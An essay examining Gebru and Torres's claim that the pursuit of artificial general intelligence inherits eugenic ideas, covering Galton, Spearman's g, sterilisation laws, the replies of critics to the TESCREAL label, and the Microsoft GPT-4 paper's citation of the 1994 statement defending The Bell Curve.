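# Does "artificial general intelligence" inherit eugenic ideas? Gebru and Torres's critique and the replies

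## Eugenics, intelligence testing and the idea of general intelligence

Eugenics is the programme of improving a human population by influencing which people are born or which traits they have. It had wide support among scientists and reformers in Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century, and American psychologists gave it a tool, the intelligence test. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the mental range of a person, has its roots in eugenics. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements with overlapping ideas about technology and the future.

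### Galton's programme

Francis Galton, an English statistician and a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, but in *Memories of My Life* he dated his first articles on race improvement to 1865. In *Eugenics*, a 1904 lecture to London's Sociological Society, he defined the subject as the science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race", and of those that develop such qualities to the full. He wanted the "useful classes" to contribute more than their share to the next generation. He left out moral character as far as possible, because people disagree about what makes a character good, and listed intelligence, which he called "ability", as one of several qualities he thought nearly everyone would want: the others were health, energy, manliness and a courteous disposition.

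In the lecture, Galton called for research into heredity, a register of "thriving" families, and social disapproval of unsuitable marriages, like that which some people already felt towards marriages between cousins. He did not propose any laws or surgery. He hoped that eugenics would enter the national conscience like a new religion. He also took it for granted that races could be ranked. He told his audience that most "barbarous races" disappear on contact with high civilisation, and that a better-bred British population would be fitter for its "vast imperial opportunities".

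Four years later, in his memoirs, Galton sorted newly married couples by the probable civic worth of their children into "desirables", "passables" and "undesirables", and complained that charity went mostly to the last group. By then he listed checking the birth-rate of the "Unfit" as the first object of eugenics, and promoting early marriage and healthy upbringing among the "Fit" as the second. Later writers called encouraging some people to have children positive eugenics and preventing others from having them negative eugenics. The difference matters greatly to the people concerned, because a grant to one couple leaves their neighbours free to have children, while sterilisation takes that freedom from those subjected to it. But both require somebody to decide who is fit, and Galton had only reputation and social position to judge by.

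### Spearman's correlations

In the same year as Galton's lecture, the English psychologist Charles Spearman expressed "ability" in statistical terms. He used the correlation coefficient, which Galton had devised while studying heredity and which Karl Pearson, who chaired the lecture, had made more mathematically rigorous. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise together in an exact straight line.

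Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, took 24 children from a village school, tested how finely they could tell apart sounds, shades and weights, and collected three gradings of their intelligence from three different people. All nine correlations between the senses and the gradings were positive, with an average of 0.38. Spearman reasoned that careless measurement drags a correlation down. To correct for this he divided by the square root of the product of two other figures, the average agreement among the gradings (0.55) and the average agreement among the senses (0.25):

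$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.25}} \approx 1.02$$

Two further checks brought the average to about 1.00, and he concluded that what the gradings had in common was the same as what the senses had in common. The first figure was above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, so it gives an idea of how rough an estimate from 24 children is.

Spearman's data from a boys' preparatory school were better. Marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics, the ability to tell pitches apart, and musical talent all correlated positively with one another. Musical talent correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with the ability to tell pitches apart (0.40). Spearman inferred that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and left its physical nature open.

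Spearman had noticed that a correlation can arise in more than one way. Two men's fortunes may rise and fall together because both hold shares in the same stock, or the link may come from a more complicated interaction of forces, as people then supposed of sunspots and the weather. He thought this distinction superficial, but it has since become the main thing psychologists dispute about his result. By 1927 he had proposed a full theory, in which general intelligence is a stable trait that nobody can observe directly and that produces the test scores (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022, *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*). Psychologists call this trait g, and psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities by tests and statistics.

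### American tests and American laws

Spearman wanted to use his 1904 result to work out which examinations best measured general intelligence, and how much general intelligence should count for a given post alongside honesty or zeal. The tests that American eugenicists took up had a separate origin. Alfred Binet devised his test in Paris in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, and its graded tasks were not based on Spearman's calculations. Henry Goddard, who directed research at a New Jersey institution for people then labelled "feeble-minded", brought the test to the United States in 1908. He read the scores as evidence of a hereditary defect and argued that people who had it should not have children.

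Other psychologists applied test scores to immigration. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), Carl Brigham of Princeton reanalysed the US Army's wartime tests and concluded that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were innately less intelligent than those from northern Europe. The Immigration Act of 1924 set quotas that sharply cut arrivals from those regions. Historians disagree about how much the tests influenced Congress, which had many other motives for restricting immigration. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930.

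The best-known sterilisation case is *Buck v. Bell*. A Virginia law of March 1924 allowed the superintendents of certain state institutions to seek the sterilisation of inmates with hereditary forms of insanity or imbecility. Carrie Buck, aged eighteen, had a baby daughter and was an inmate of the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, as was her mother. The evidence against her included a mental age of nine on the Stanford–Binet, an American revision of Binet's test. On 2 May 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the sterilisation order, with one justice dissenting. Holmes (1927) wrote for the majority that the principle behind compulsory vaccination "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and added, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." His opinion does not mention an intelligence test; he took the findings of fact from the lower courts. The historian Paul Lombardo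 later found school records showing that Buck's daughter, Vivian, earned ordinary marks and a place on the honour roll before she died at eight.

Thirty-one states eventually ran sterilisation programmes, often using the wording of the Virginia law. They sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California, according to the introduction to *Buck v. Bell* on Teaching American History, a website of historical documents. The laws did not depend on intelligence tests, since Indiana passed the first one in 1907, a year before Goddard imported Binet's test. But a test score made a superintendent's opinion look like a measurement, and it let officials apply that opinion to people whom nobody would have identified by looking at them.

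### What g is, and what it leaves open

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, reasoning and memory, and the scores on any two tests have a correlation of 0.6.

| | Vocabulary | Reasoning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Memory | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Put the tests on a common scale, so that each has a variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread) of 1. The total variance is then 3. Now look for the one weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much of this spread as possible, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. That sum is the first principal component, and its variance is its eigenvalue. Because the three tests play identical parts here, the best weights are equal, each $1/\sqrt{3}$, and the eigenvalue is the sum of all nine entries in the table divided by 3:

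$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.6}{3} = 2.2$$

The first component has an eigenvalue of 2.2 out of a total of 3, so it accounts for about 73% of the variance. The other two have eigenvalues of 0.4 each. One number per person can therefore replace three, losing about a quarter of the variance.

Psychometricians usually prefer factor analysis, a related method that sets aside whatever is specific to each test. In this example, it gives a single factor that correlates about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with each test and accounts for 60% of the variance. In real sets of tests, a single factor more often accounts for 40 to 50%.

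So these scores do have a g, but that doesn't settle whether anything in the people who took the tests corresponds to it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the two possibilities with comparisons. If someone takes readings from a batch of mediocre thermometers in many places, factor analysis will yield one factor, temperature, which is a real quantity that causes the readings. An economic index also sums up many figures in one, but it rises because companies prosper and doesn't cause them to. Spearman's later theory treats g like temperature, though the arithmetic above is consistent with either view.

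The psychologists van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed how the index reading could come about. They borrowed equations from ecology, where species in a lake can help one another to flourish. In their model each ability grows along an S-shaped curve towards a limit of its own, and each gives the others a small push. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. When growth stops, the level $x_i$ of each ability is

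$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $K_i$ is that ability's own limit and $M_{ij}$ is the strength of the push from ability $j$.

In the three-test example, suppose the three limits vary across people independently of one another and by the same amount, so that they have no common cause, and every push is about 0.236. Someone whose vocabulary limit is one point above average is then about 1.17 points higher in vocabulary and about 0.36 points higher in both reasoning and memory. The correlations between the tests are all 0.6, which gives the same table, eigenvalue of 2.2 and 73% as before, even though nothing in the model corresponds to g.

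The original simulation was larger, with 16 abilities and 1,000 simulated people. Pushes of only 0.05 gave correlations near 0.5 and a single dominant factor, and the pattern held when a few of the pushes were negative. Van der Maas and colleagues also point out that in the simplest case, where all the pushes are equal in one model and all the factor loadings are equal in the other, the two models imply exactly the same table of covariances, so no one could tell them apart using test data from a single sitting, however much there was. An older alternative, the sampling theory of Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike, holds that any two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same small mental processes.

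Testing the same people more than once can better distinguish mutual reinforcement from g theory. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutual-reinforcement model fitted these changes better than g theory did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the finding in 227 children aged six to eight.

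This is good evidence that the pushes exist, at least between those two abilities. It does not rule out a common cause as well, and van der Maas and colleagues allow in their 2017 paper that all three explanations may be partly right. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that g looks stable from about age three, whereas under mutual reinforcement the correlations should grow through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise is mistaken. Researchers still do not agree on what g physically is, after a century of candidates from brain size to processing speed.

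### Scores, heredity and race

People who argue about intelligence often treat three questions as one: whether g is a sound summary of test scores, whether differences between individuals are heritable, and whether differences between racial groups are genetic.

The positive correlations between scores on different cognitive tests are among the most reliable findings in psychology, and a single score sums them up fairly well. A person can accept this and use g only as shorthand for performance on a set of tests, without taking a view on what causes the correlations. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call this the deflationary reading. It leaves open whether the tests cover everything worth calling intelligence.

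Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population living in particular conditions, that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies commonly estimate it at half or more for adult test scores in wealthy countries. That figure does not show that there is a single underlying g, because in the mutual-reinforcement model genes can influence the limit of each ability separately. It also does not mean that half of any one person's score comes from genes, or that a change in environment could not shift everyone's scores.

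It also does not answer the third question. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin made famous an illustration of why. One handful from a bag of genetically varied seed grows in rich, even soil and another in poor, even soil. Within each plot the plants share the same conditions, so every difference in height is genetic and heritability is 100%. If the plants in the rich soil average 100 centimetres and those in the poor soil 70, the whole 30-centimetre gap comes from the soil, since both handfuls came from the same bag.

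Test scores have followed a similar pattern. In many countries the average rose by about three IQ points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain, while scores within each generation stayed substantially heritable. Racial groups in the United States have differed for centuries in wealth, schooling and treatment by others, so their environments are clearly not the same. Lewontin's example shows that it would take another kind of evidence to establish that genes contribute to a gap between groups. It does not rule out such a contribution, but the prevailing scientific view is that no such evidence supports a genetic explanation of the racial gaps. Race science, meaning work that claims races are distinct biological groups ranked by inborn traits such as intelligence, depends on a yes to the third question, but its proponents have often offered evidence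 for the second instead. The three questions were confused again in 1994, in the disputes over *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book on intelligence and class in America, and over a newspaper statement that defended the research behind it.

The term "AGI" applies the phrase "general intelligence", originally used for people, to machines. It usually means a machine that can do a wide range of mental tasks at about human level or above, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that it has no agreed definition. Gebru and Torres ask whether the movement to build such a machine grew out of eugenics and still holds eugenic attitudes, including a concern with ranking people by intelligence.

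## Gebru and Torres's historical argument and the replies to it

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, a year after they began using the acronym in public. Gebru, known for her research on bias in AI systems, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres was for years a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the far future, and then became one of that movement's harshest critics. In the abstract, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They then ask why so many people in AI treat building one as an unquestioned goal, and answer that the values behind the goal come from Anglo-American eugenics.

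### From Huxley to the AGI companies

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenics, from Galton to the sterilisation laws, tried to change a population over many generations by controlling who had children. Second-wave eugenics aims to enhance people through genetic engineering and other technologies, and could in theory do so within one generation. Anuja Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dates the second wave's rise to the 1990s.

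The biologist Julian Huxley connects transhumanism with eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, in which he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Both interests appear in the essay, where he also wrote of population policy that "quality of people, not mere quantity, is what we must aim at". Huxley was a committed eugenicist but not a Nazi sympathiser, and in *We Europeans* (1935) he and the anthropologist Alfred Haddon attacked the idea of pure races. Modern transhumanists, including Nick Bostrom, credit him with the word.

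In a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle. The other six movements extend it or share members with it. Globaia, a non-profit that makes science visualisations, wrote notes on the paper, and the dates below mostly follow them.

| Movement | Central idea | Beginnings |
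|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond present human limits | Huxley's essay, 1957; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring a rupture in history | The word dates from 1991 |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010, with Russian forerunners |
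| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective Altruism | Use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously | The word dates from 2017 |

The last step of the argument concerns the people who founded and funded AGI projects, and it is well documented. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had won a prize from the Singularity Institute, which the Rationalist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both donors to that institute, were early investors in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic the next year.

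Some of the founders and early money came from these movements. Torres goes further in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, claiming that the ideologies are "a central reason" why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI. The funding record does not settle that, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon later put in far more than the early donors had, and the hope of profit is enough to explain their investment.

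There is also a dispute about whether transhumanism is eugenics. It plainly is under a broad definition that covers any attempt to change what traits people have. Torres calls it "uncontroversially" a version of "liberal eugenics", in which parents, not the state, make the choices. Bostrom has said that he does not support eugenics as commonly understood, though he does support some practices that bioethicists classify as eugenics, such as genetic screening during fertility treatment. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether leaving the choice to parents removes what was wrong with the old programme. Torres thinks a liberal programme would become illiberal in practice. One common argument for this is that once most parents enhance their children, the rest will find it hard to refuse. The reply is that private schooling creates the same pressure, and few people call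 it eugenics.

Torres (2025) takes the comparison further in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, arguing that Thiel hopes to transform the human species itself, whereas the old eugenicists favoured certain groups within it.

### Four shared properties

Jaiswal lists four properties that, according to Gebru and Torres, unite the bundle. The movements have common roots in first-wave eugenics and overlapping memberships today. They share an eschatology, a belief about humanity's final fate, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. Discriminatory attitudes are found throughout the movements. They also have great influence, especially through technology billionaires.

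Bostrom's career is the best evidence for treating these movements as one bundle. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that for years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres said the acronym began as a convenience, because listing every such person's affiliations had made the draft unmanageable.

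Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI may not know how close they are to these ideas. They claim that the ideologies "drive the AGI race even though not everyone associated with the goal" accepts them. This qualification makes the argument more plausible, but it also means that a finding about the ideologues' attitudes would not automatically apply to the engineers.

### The evidence about attitudes

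Gebru and Torres call the attitudes of first-wave eugenics "pervasive within the TESCREAL community". DAIR describes them as "widespread within the movement to build AGI", a larger and rather different group.

The worst item is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. In a discussion of whether blunt speech is worth the offence it causes, he wrote that black people were more stupid than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023, saying that he completely repudiated the email and that it had not represented his views even in 1996. He said he would leave the debate over whether genes contribute to racial gaps in test scores to people who knew more, which critics took as a refusal to reject race science. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email. Oxford investigated and told Bostrom that it did not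 consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Other messages on the list ranked races by intelligence, according to Globaia, while some members worried that the press would call transhumanists neo-Nazis.

Gebru and Torres also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He included "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenic worry that less intelligent people have more children. But he noted that IQ scores had been rising, and he thought natural evolution was too slow to matter before technology made the question irrelevant. The paper is therefore poor evidence that he feared such a decline, though it is better evidence that he found the category natural. One of his reasons for not worrying was that parents would soon be able to choose more intelligent children.

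Gebru and Torres trace the bundle's "obsession with IQ" to the early eugenicists. The example closest to the old practice is PELTIV, a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tried out on people. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, since only an IQ above 120 earned any. Working on AI counted for more than working on poverty. Cremer also reported that the person behind the score told her the organisation had dropped it. PELTIV ranked people's worth to a cause partly by IQ, an idea similar to Galton's, but it was not eugenics, because nobody proposed using it to decide who should have children.

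Torres also said that several leading longtermists had cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, with approval. Citing Murray approvingly does not necessarily mean agreeing with him about race. Scott Alexander, an influential Rationalist blogger, objected in 2021 when The New York Times linked him to Murray, because he had agreed with Murray about poverty, not race. His objection was fair with respect to that passage, but in a private 2014 email, which the recipient later published, he had written that hereditarian claims about race were probably partly correct.

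The case of Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, fits less well. In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), he and Helga Kuhse defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Disability activists find this abhorrent, and it involves judging some lives less worth living than others. But the argument concerns the suffering of the child and the family, not the heredity of a population.

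Quotations like these can prove that prominent people held certain views and that a community kept those people in positions of honour, but they cannot show that a view is widespread. Suppose 20,000 people have written on the relevant forums over thirty years. A patient reader could collect thirty damning quotations if 1% of them (200 people) accepted race science, and might collect the same thirty if half of them did.

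To find the proportion, someone would have to survey AI company staff as well as forum users, anonymously, because people hide unpopular opinions. The questions would have to separate belief in IQ as a useful score from belief in genetic differences between races. The survey would also need a comparison group, such as academics or engineers in other industries, because calling these beliefs "widespread" means little if they are equally common everywhere. No published survey appears to have done this. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that the critics of TESCREAL themselves accept that nobody knows how far AI developers endorse these ideologies.

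### Where the term and the goal came from

Torres said in Truthdig that Goertzel "christened the term AGI in 2007", but the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Gubrud was warning about an arms race, and he later published an essay called *Why Transhumanism Won't Work*.

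His usage did not catch on. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, and Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested the title "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, another contributor, says he also helped coin the term. The book appeared in 2007, a series of conferences spread the term, and Legg brought it to DeepMind.

The correction does little to weaken Gebru and Torres's argument. The first person to use the phrase was not a transhumanist, but the people who popularized it associated with transhumanists. Gebru said in the same conversation that reading Goertzel persuaded her the link was "direct", because he wanted to create what he called transhuman AGI.

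A bigger difficulty for Gebru and Torres's argument is that the goal of AGI is much older than the name. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They were describing AGI without using the term, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism, and their proposal contains nothing about heredity or ranking people.

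Gebru thinks that eugenic undertones run through AI from McCarthy's generation onwards, and she referred to other writers on the subject. Even if the early researchers held such attitudes, it would take further evidence to show that these gave the Dartmouth group its goal. A simpler history fits the record better. The founders of AI wanted to build general machines, most of their successors settled for narrower tasks after repeated disappointments, and around 2000 a small group with strong transhumanist ties revived the original goal, renamed it and found money for it. On this account, the AGI movement descends partly from eugenicists, through Huxley, but the aim of building a generally intelligent machine has a separate origin.

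### One movement or several?

The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly said that the TESCREAL account ignores many other strands in the history of AI, and he called it "highly polemical". One such strand is the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built their General Problem Solver in the late 1950s to model human thought. Newell was still working towards a single theory of the mind thirty years later. In May 2026 Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addresses Lazar's complaint about tone but not the omissions.

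Other critics deny that the seven movements belong together. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. But both assume that human minds are not special and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would see as alike in believing in elections and free speech.

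Brennan objects that Torres infers a single creed from these shared premises, as if anyone who held one of the beliefs held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and some donate to buy malaria nets. Brennan also thinks the disagreement over priorities is mostly about facts, since someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

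Torres has replied that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare do not count as TESCREALists. This answers the complaint, but if people count only when they hold the relevant views about AGI and the future, then it is partly true by definition that TESCREALists hold those views. Brennan's article hardly discusses the charge of eugenics, so a reader could accept all of it and still think Gebru and Torres are right about Huxley and Bostrom.

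Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked, "I've never in my life met a cosmist", and added that he was apparently great friends with them. This probably describes Rationalist social life accurately. But the paper's account of modern cosmism rests heavily on Goertzel, who did more than almost anyone to popularise the term AGI, so cosmism matters more to the history of AGI than it does to Habryka's circle.

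Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, went furthest in a 2023 essay that called the theory a left-wing conspiracy theory. They argue that Gebru and Torres imagine a network of companies, universities and charities behind a toxic set of ideas, and link it to racism and right-wing politics, although some of the philosophies contradict one another. The word "conspiracy" seems wrong, since Gebru and Torres cite public grants, shared offices and signed articles, and their argument does not require a secret plan. The objection to the links is stronger, because sharing an office or a funder is weak evidence that two people share an opinion about race. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* likens the TESCREAL label to a national stereotype, since both treat a varied group as uniform.

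### Testing a system with no defined purpose

The argument about safety tests is separate from the historical one. Engineers who build a tool for a set task can specify its inputs and what counts as failure, and then test it. For example, the makers of a program that reads mammograms can test it on mammograms and count the cancers it misses. Gebru and Torres call a system built for no defined set of tasks "unscoped". OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition sets a level of performance without listing the jobs, so no one can design a test that covers them.

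None of these steps mentions Galton or Huxley, and an unscoped system would be just as hard to test if neither man had lived. Conversely, a machine built in 1912 to score Henry Goddard's intelligence tests would have had a clear scope and a eugenic purpose. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise bases its case against that goal on six "traps" that make it harder to tell hype from reality.

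The argument has limits. A hospital can test a general chatbot for one job, such as summarising patients' notes, much as it would test a narrow tool. Developers can also look for particular dangers, such as help with building weapons, without listing every use. Such tests can show that a system is dangerous, or good enough for one job, but not that it is safe for everything its maker invites people to do with it. Gebru and Torres attack that claim of general safety. This criticism seems to me the part of their paper that a reader who rejects the genealogy has most reason to keep.

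### The argument in 2026

Writers now often use the genealogy as a premise. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, traces the excitement about AGI to beliefs that have moved from the fringe of the technology industry into ordinary debate, and notes that SpaceX made the approach of AGI a large part of its pitch to investors. Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, which Black Agenda Report's *Exorcising AI* (2026) reviewed in October, has brought the subject to a wider public. Gebru herself emphasized a different point when she was interviewed after winning a Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argued that company leaders advertise all-powerful systems to escape liability under existing law.

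The most ambitious scholarly use of Gebru and Torres's argument is Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (November 2026). They cite Gebru and Torres for the claim that the AI safety movement has eugenic roots, and infer that its neglect of racism is no accident. They then use language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

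Those numbers are striking, but they partly result from the method. Each paper could go into only one class, and Silva and Oduro defined "AI ethics" as research on harms such as discrimination and "AI safety" as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe in highly capable systems. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore count as ethics almost by definition. A second finding depends less on the sorting. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This is decent evidence that the two fields work separately, but it doesn't show why, since an ordinary division of labour between specialists would produce the same pattern as an inheritance from eugenics.

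## The Microsoft paper that cited the 1994 statement on intelligence

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on their experiments with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. They called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of an AGI system. They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that The Wall Street Journal printed in 1994, in which 52 researchers defended the science behind *The Bell Curve*. The paper cited this statement, which directly linked its account of AGI to research on race and IQ.

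### How the citation came to light

The first complaints were about the paper's AGI claim, not its citation of the 1994 statement. The day after the announcement, the psychologist Gary Marcus called the claim silly because it was "entirely open to interpretation", and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early AGI.

The earliest public objection to the definition appears to be *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), a livestream of 7 April 2023 from the show on which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna criticize AI papers. Hanna directs research at the institute that Gebru founded. In their introduction, Bubeck and his coauthors had credited the definition to "a group of 52 psychologists". Bender told viewers that she followed the citation after noticing a remark late in the paper about needing a more robust definition of intelligence. She saw *The Bell Curve* in the source's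 first sentence and briefly hoped that the psychologists were correcting the book. When she found that they were defending the research, she read out their figures on racial groups and called the citation "astonishing".

Five days later, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason published a brief note, *Linda Gottfredson*, which linked the definition to a profile of its author by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups. Around the same time, the Reddit user ZenosTortoise pointed out that Bubeck had also used the definition in a talk about GPT-4.

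Bender and Hanna write in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book *The AI Con* (2025), that they told Bubeck about the context and contents of the statement, and that he and his coauthors "quickly scrubbed" both the citation and the definition. They credit him for this but don't say when it happened. They describe the revised paper as having a preliminary definition with no references to psychology or cognitive neuroscience. The only account of the change comes from these critics, and the Microsoft authors do not appear to have explained it in public.

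Gebru and Torres's historical argument does not depend on this episode, and it would be no weaker if Microsoft had cited a dictionary.

### The quarrel over The Bell Curve

Richard Herrnstein, a Harvard psychologist, and Charles Murray, a political scientist, argued in *The Bell Curve* that IQ increasingly determined which class Americans ended up in. They thought it highly likely that both genes and environment contributed to racial gaps in average scores, but said they were "resolutely agnostic" about the mix. They also worried that women with low scores were having a disproportionate share of children, and proposed ending welfare payments that they thought encouraged this. The proposal is close to Galton's aim of checking the birth-rate of the "Unfit".

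Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, believed that critics of *The Bell Curve* were misinforming the public about intelligence research. She offered The Wall Street Journal an essay. The editor, David Brooks, turned it down but said he would consider a short statement with 10 to 15 expert signatures if it reached him within two weeks. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), the resulting statement, lists 25 numbered conclusions. Gottfredson drafted it, asked half a dozen leading researchers to check it, and faxed it to others for their signatures. Those asked to sign could not revise it, and she did not tell them who else had signed.

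Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the statement. By the deadline 100 had replied, of whom 52 signed and 48 declined. She listed the other 31 as people she had not located in time. Of those who declined, 11 did not know enough to say whether the statement represented mainstream opinion. Another 11 disagreed with its content, including four who rejected the concept of general intelligence. Sixteen raised no objection to the content but disliked the presentation, feared for their jobs or funding, did not want the association, or did not want to sign at that time. The other 10 gave no reason.

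Neither the number of signatures nor the share of invitees who signed is a fair measure of opinion in the field, because Gottfredson drew up the list of invitees herself, partly from the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence*, and had only a few days to reach people. She takes the quick support of so many scholars as a sign that the statement was mainstream, but a critic could answer that only 40% of those invited signed. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, refused to sign and counted only ten experts on measurement among the signatories.

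According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, at least 20 of the statement's signatories had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation set up in 1937 to promote eugenics and research on heredity. Two signatories, J. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn, later ran it. Bender and Hanna therefore have good grounds for connecting the statement with eugenics, whatever its 25 points contain.

### What the signatories claimed

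The Microsoft paper defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The definition does not mention heredity or race.

Five of the later points concern differences between individuals. The signatories put the heritability of IQ between 0.4 and 0.8, and inferred from most of the estimates that genes contribute more than environment to differences in individuals' scores. They denied that anyone is born with a fixed level of intelligence, but said that scores settle during childhood and change little afterward.

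The 1994 statement reported average IQs of roughly 100 for white Americans and 85 for black Americans, with Hispanic groups about midway between and Jews and East Asians somewhat above whites. It noted that the ranges overlap considerably and that every group has members at every level. It denied that the tests were culturally biased against black Americans and reported no persuasive evidence that the gaps were closing.

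They wrote that there was "no definitive answer" to what causes the gaps. They warned readers not to assume that whatever makes individuals differ within a group also makes the groups differ, which is the point of Lewontin's seed example. They said most experts think that environment matters here, "but that genetics could be involved too".

This is more cautious than a reader of *The AI Con* would expect. Bender and Hanna quote two sentences from the statement, one about genes outweighing environment and one about scores changing little after childhood. Both concern individuals, the first explicitly. But their next paragraph begins "These claims about the inherent hierarchies of racial intelligence", as if the quotations had been about race. They also replace the word "however" in the second quotation with an ellipsis, removing the link back to the denial that intelligence is fixed at birth.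 The group averages that Bender read out on the livestream would have been better evidence, because they are claims about race. Bender and Hanna also write that *The Bell Curve* attributes racial differences mostly to genes, which goes further than Herrnstein and Murray did.

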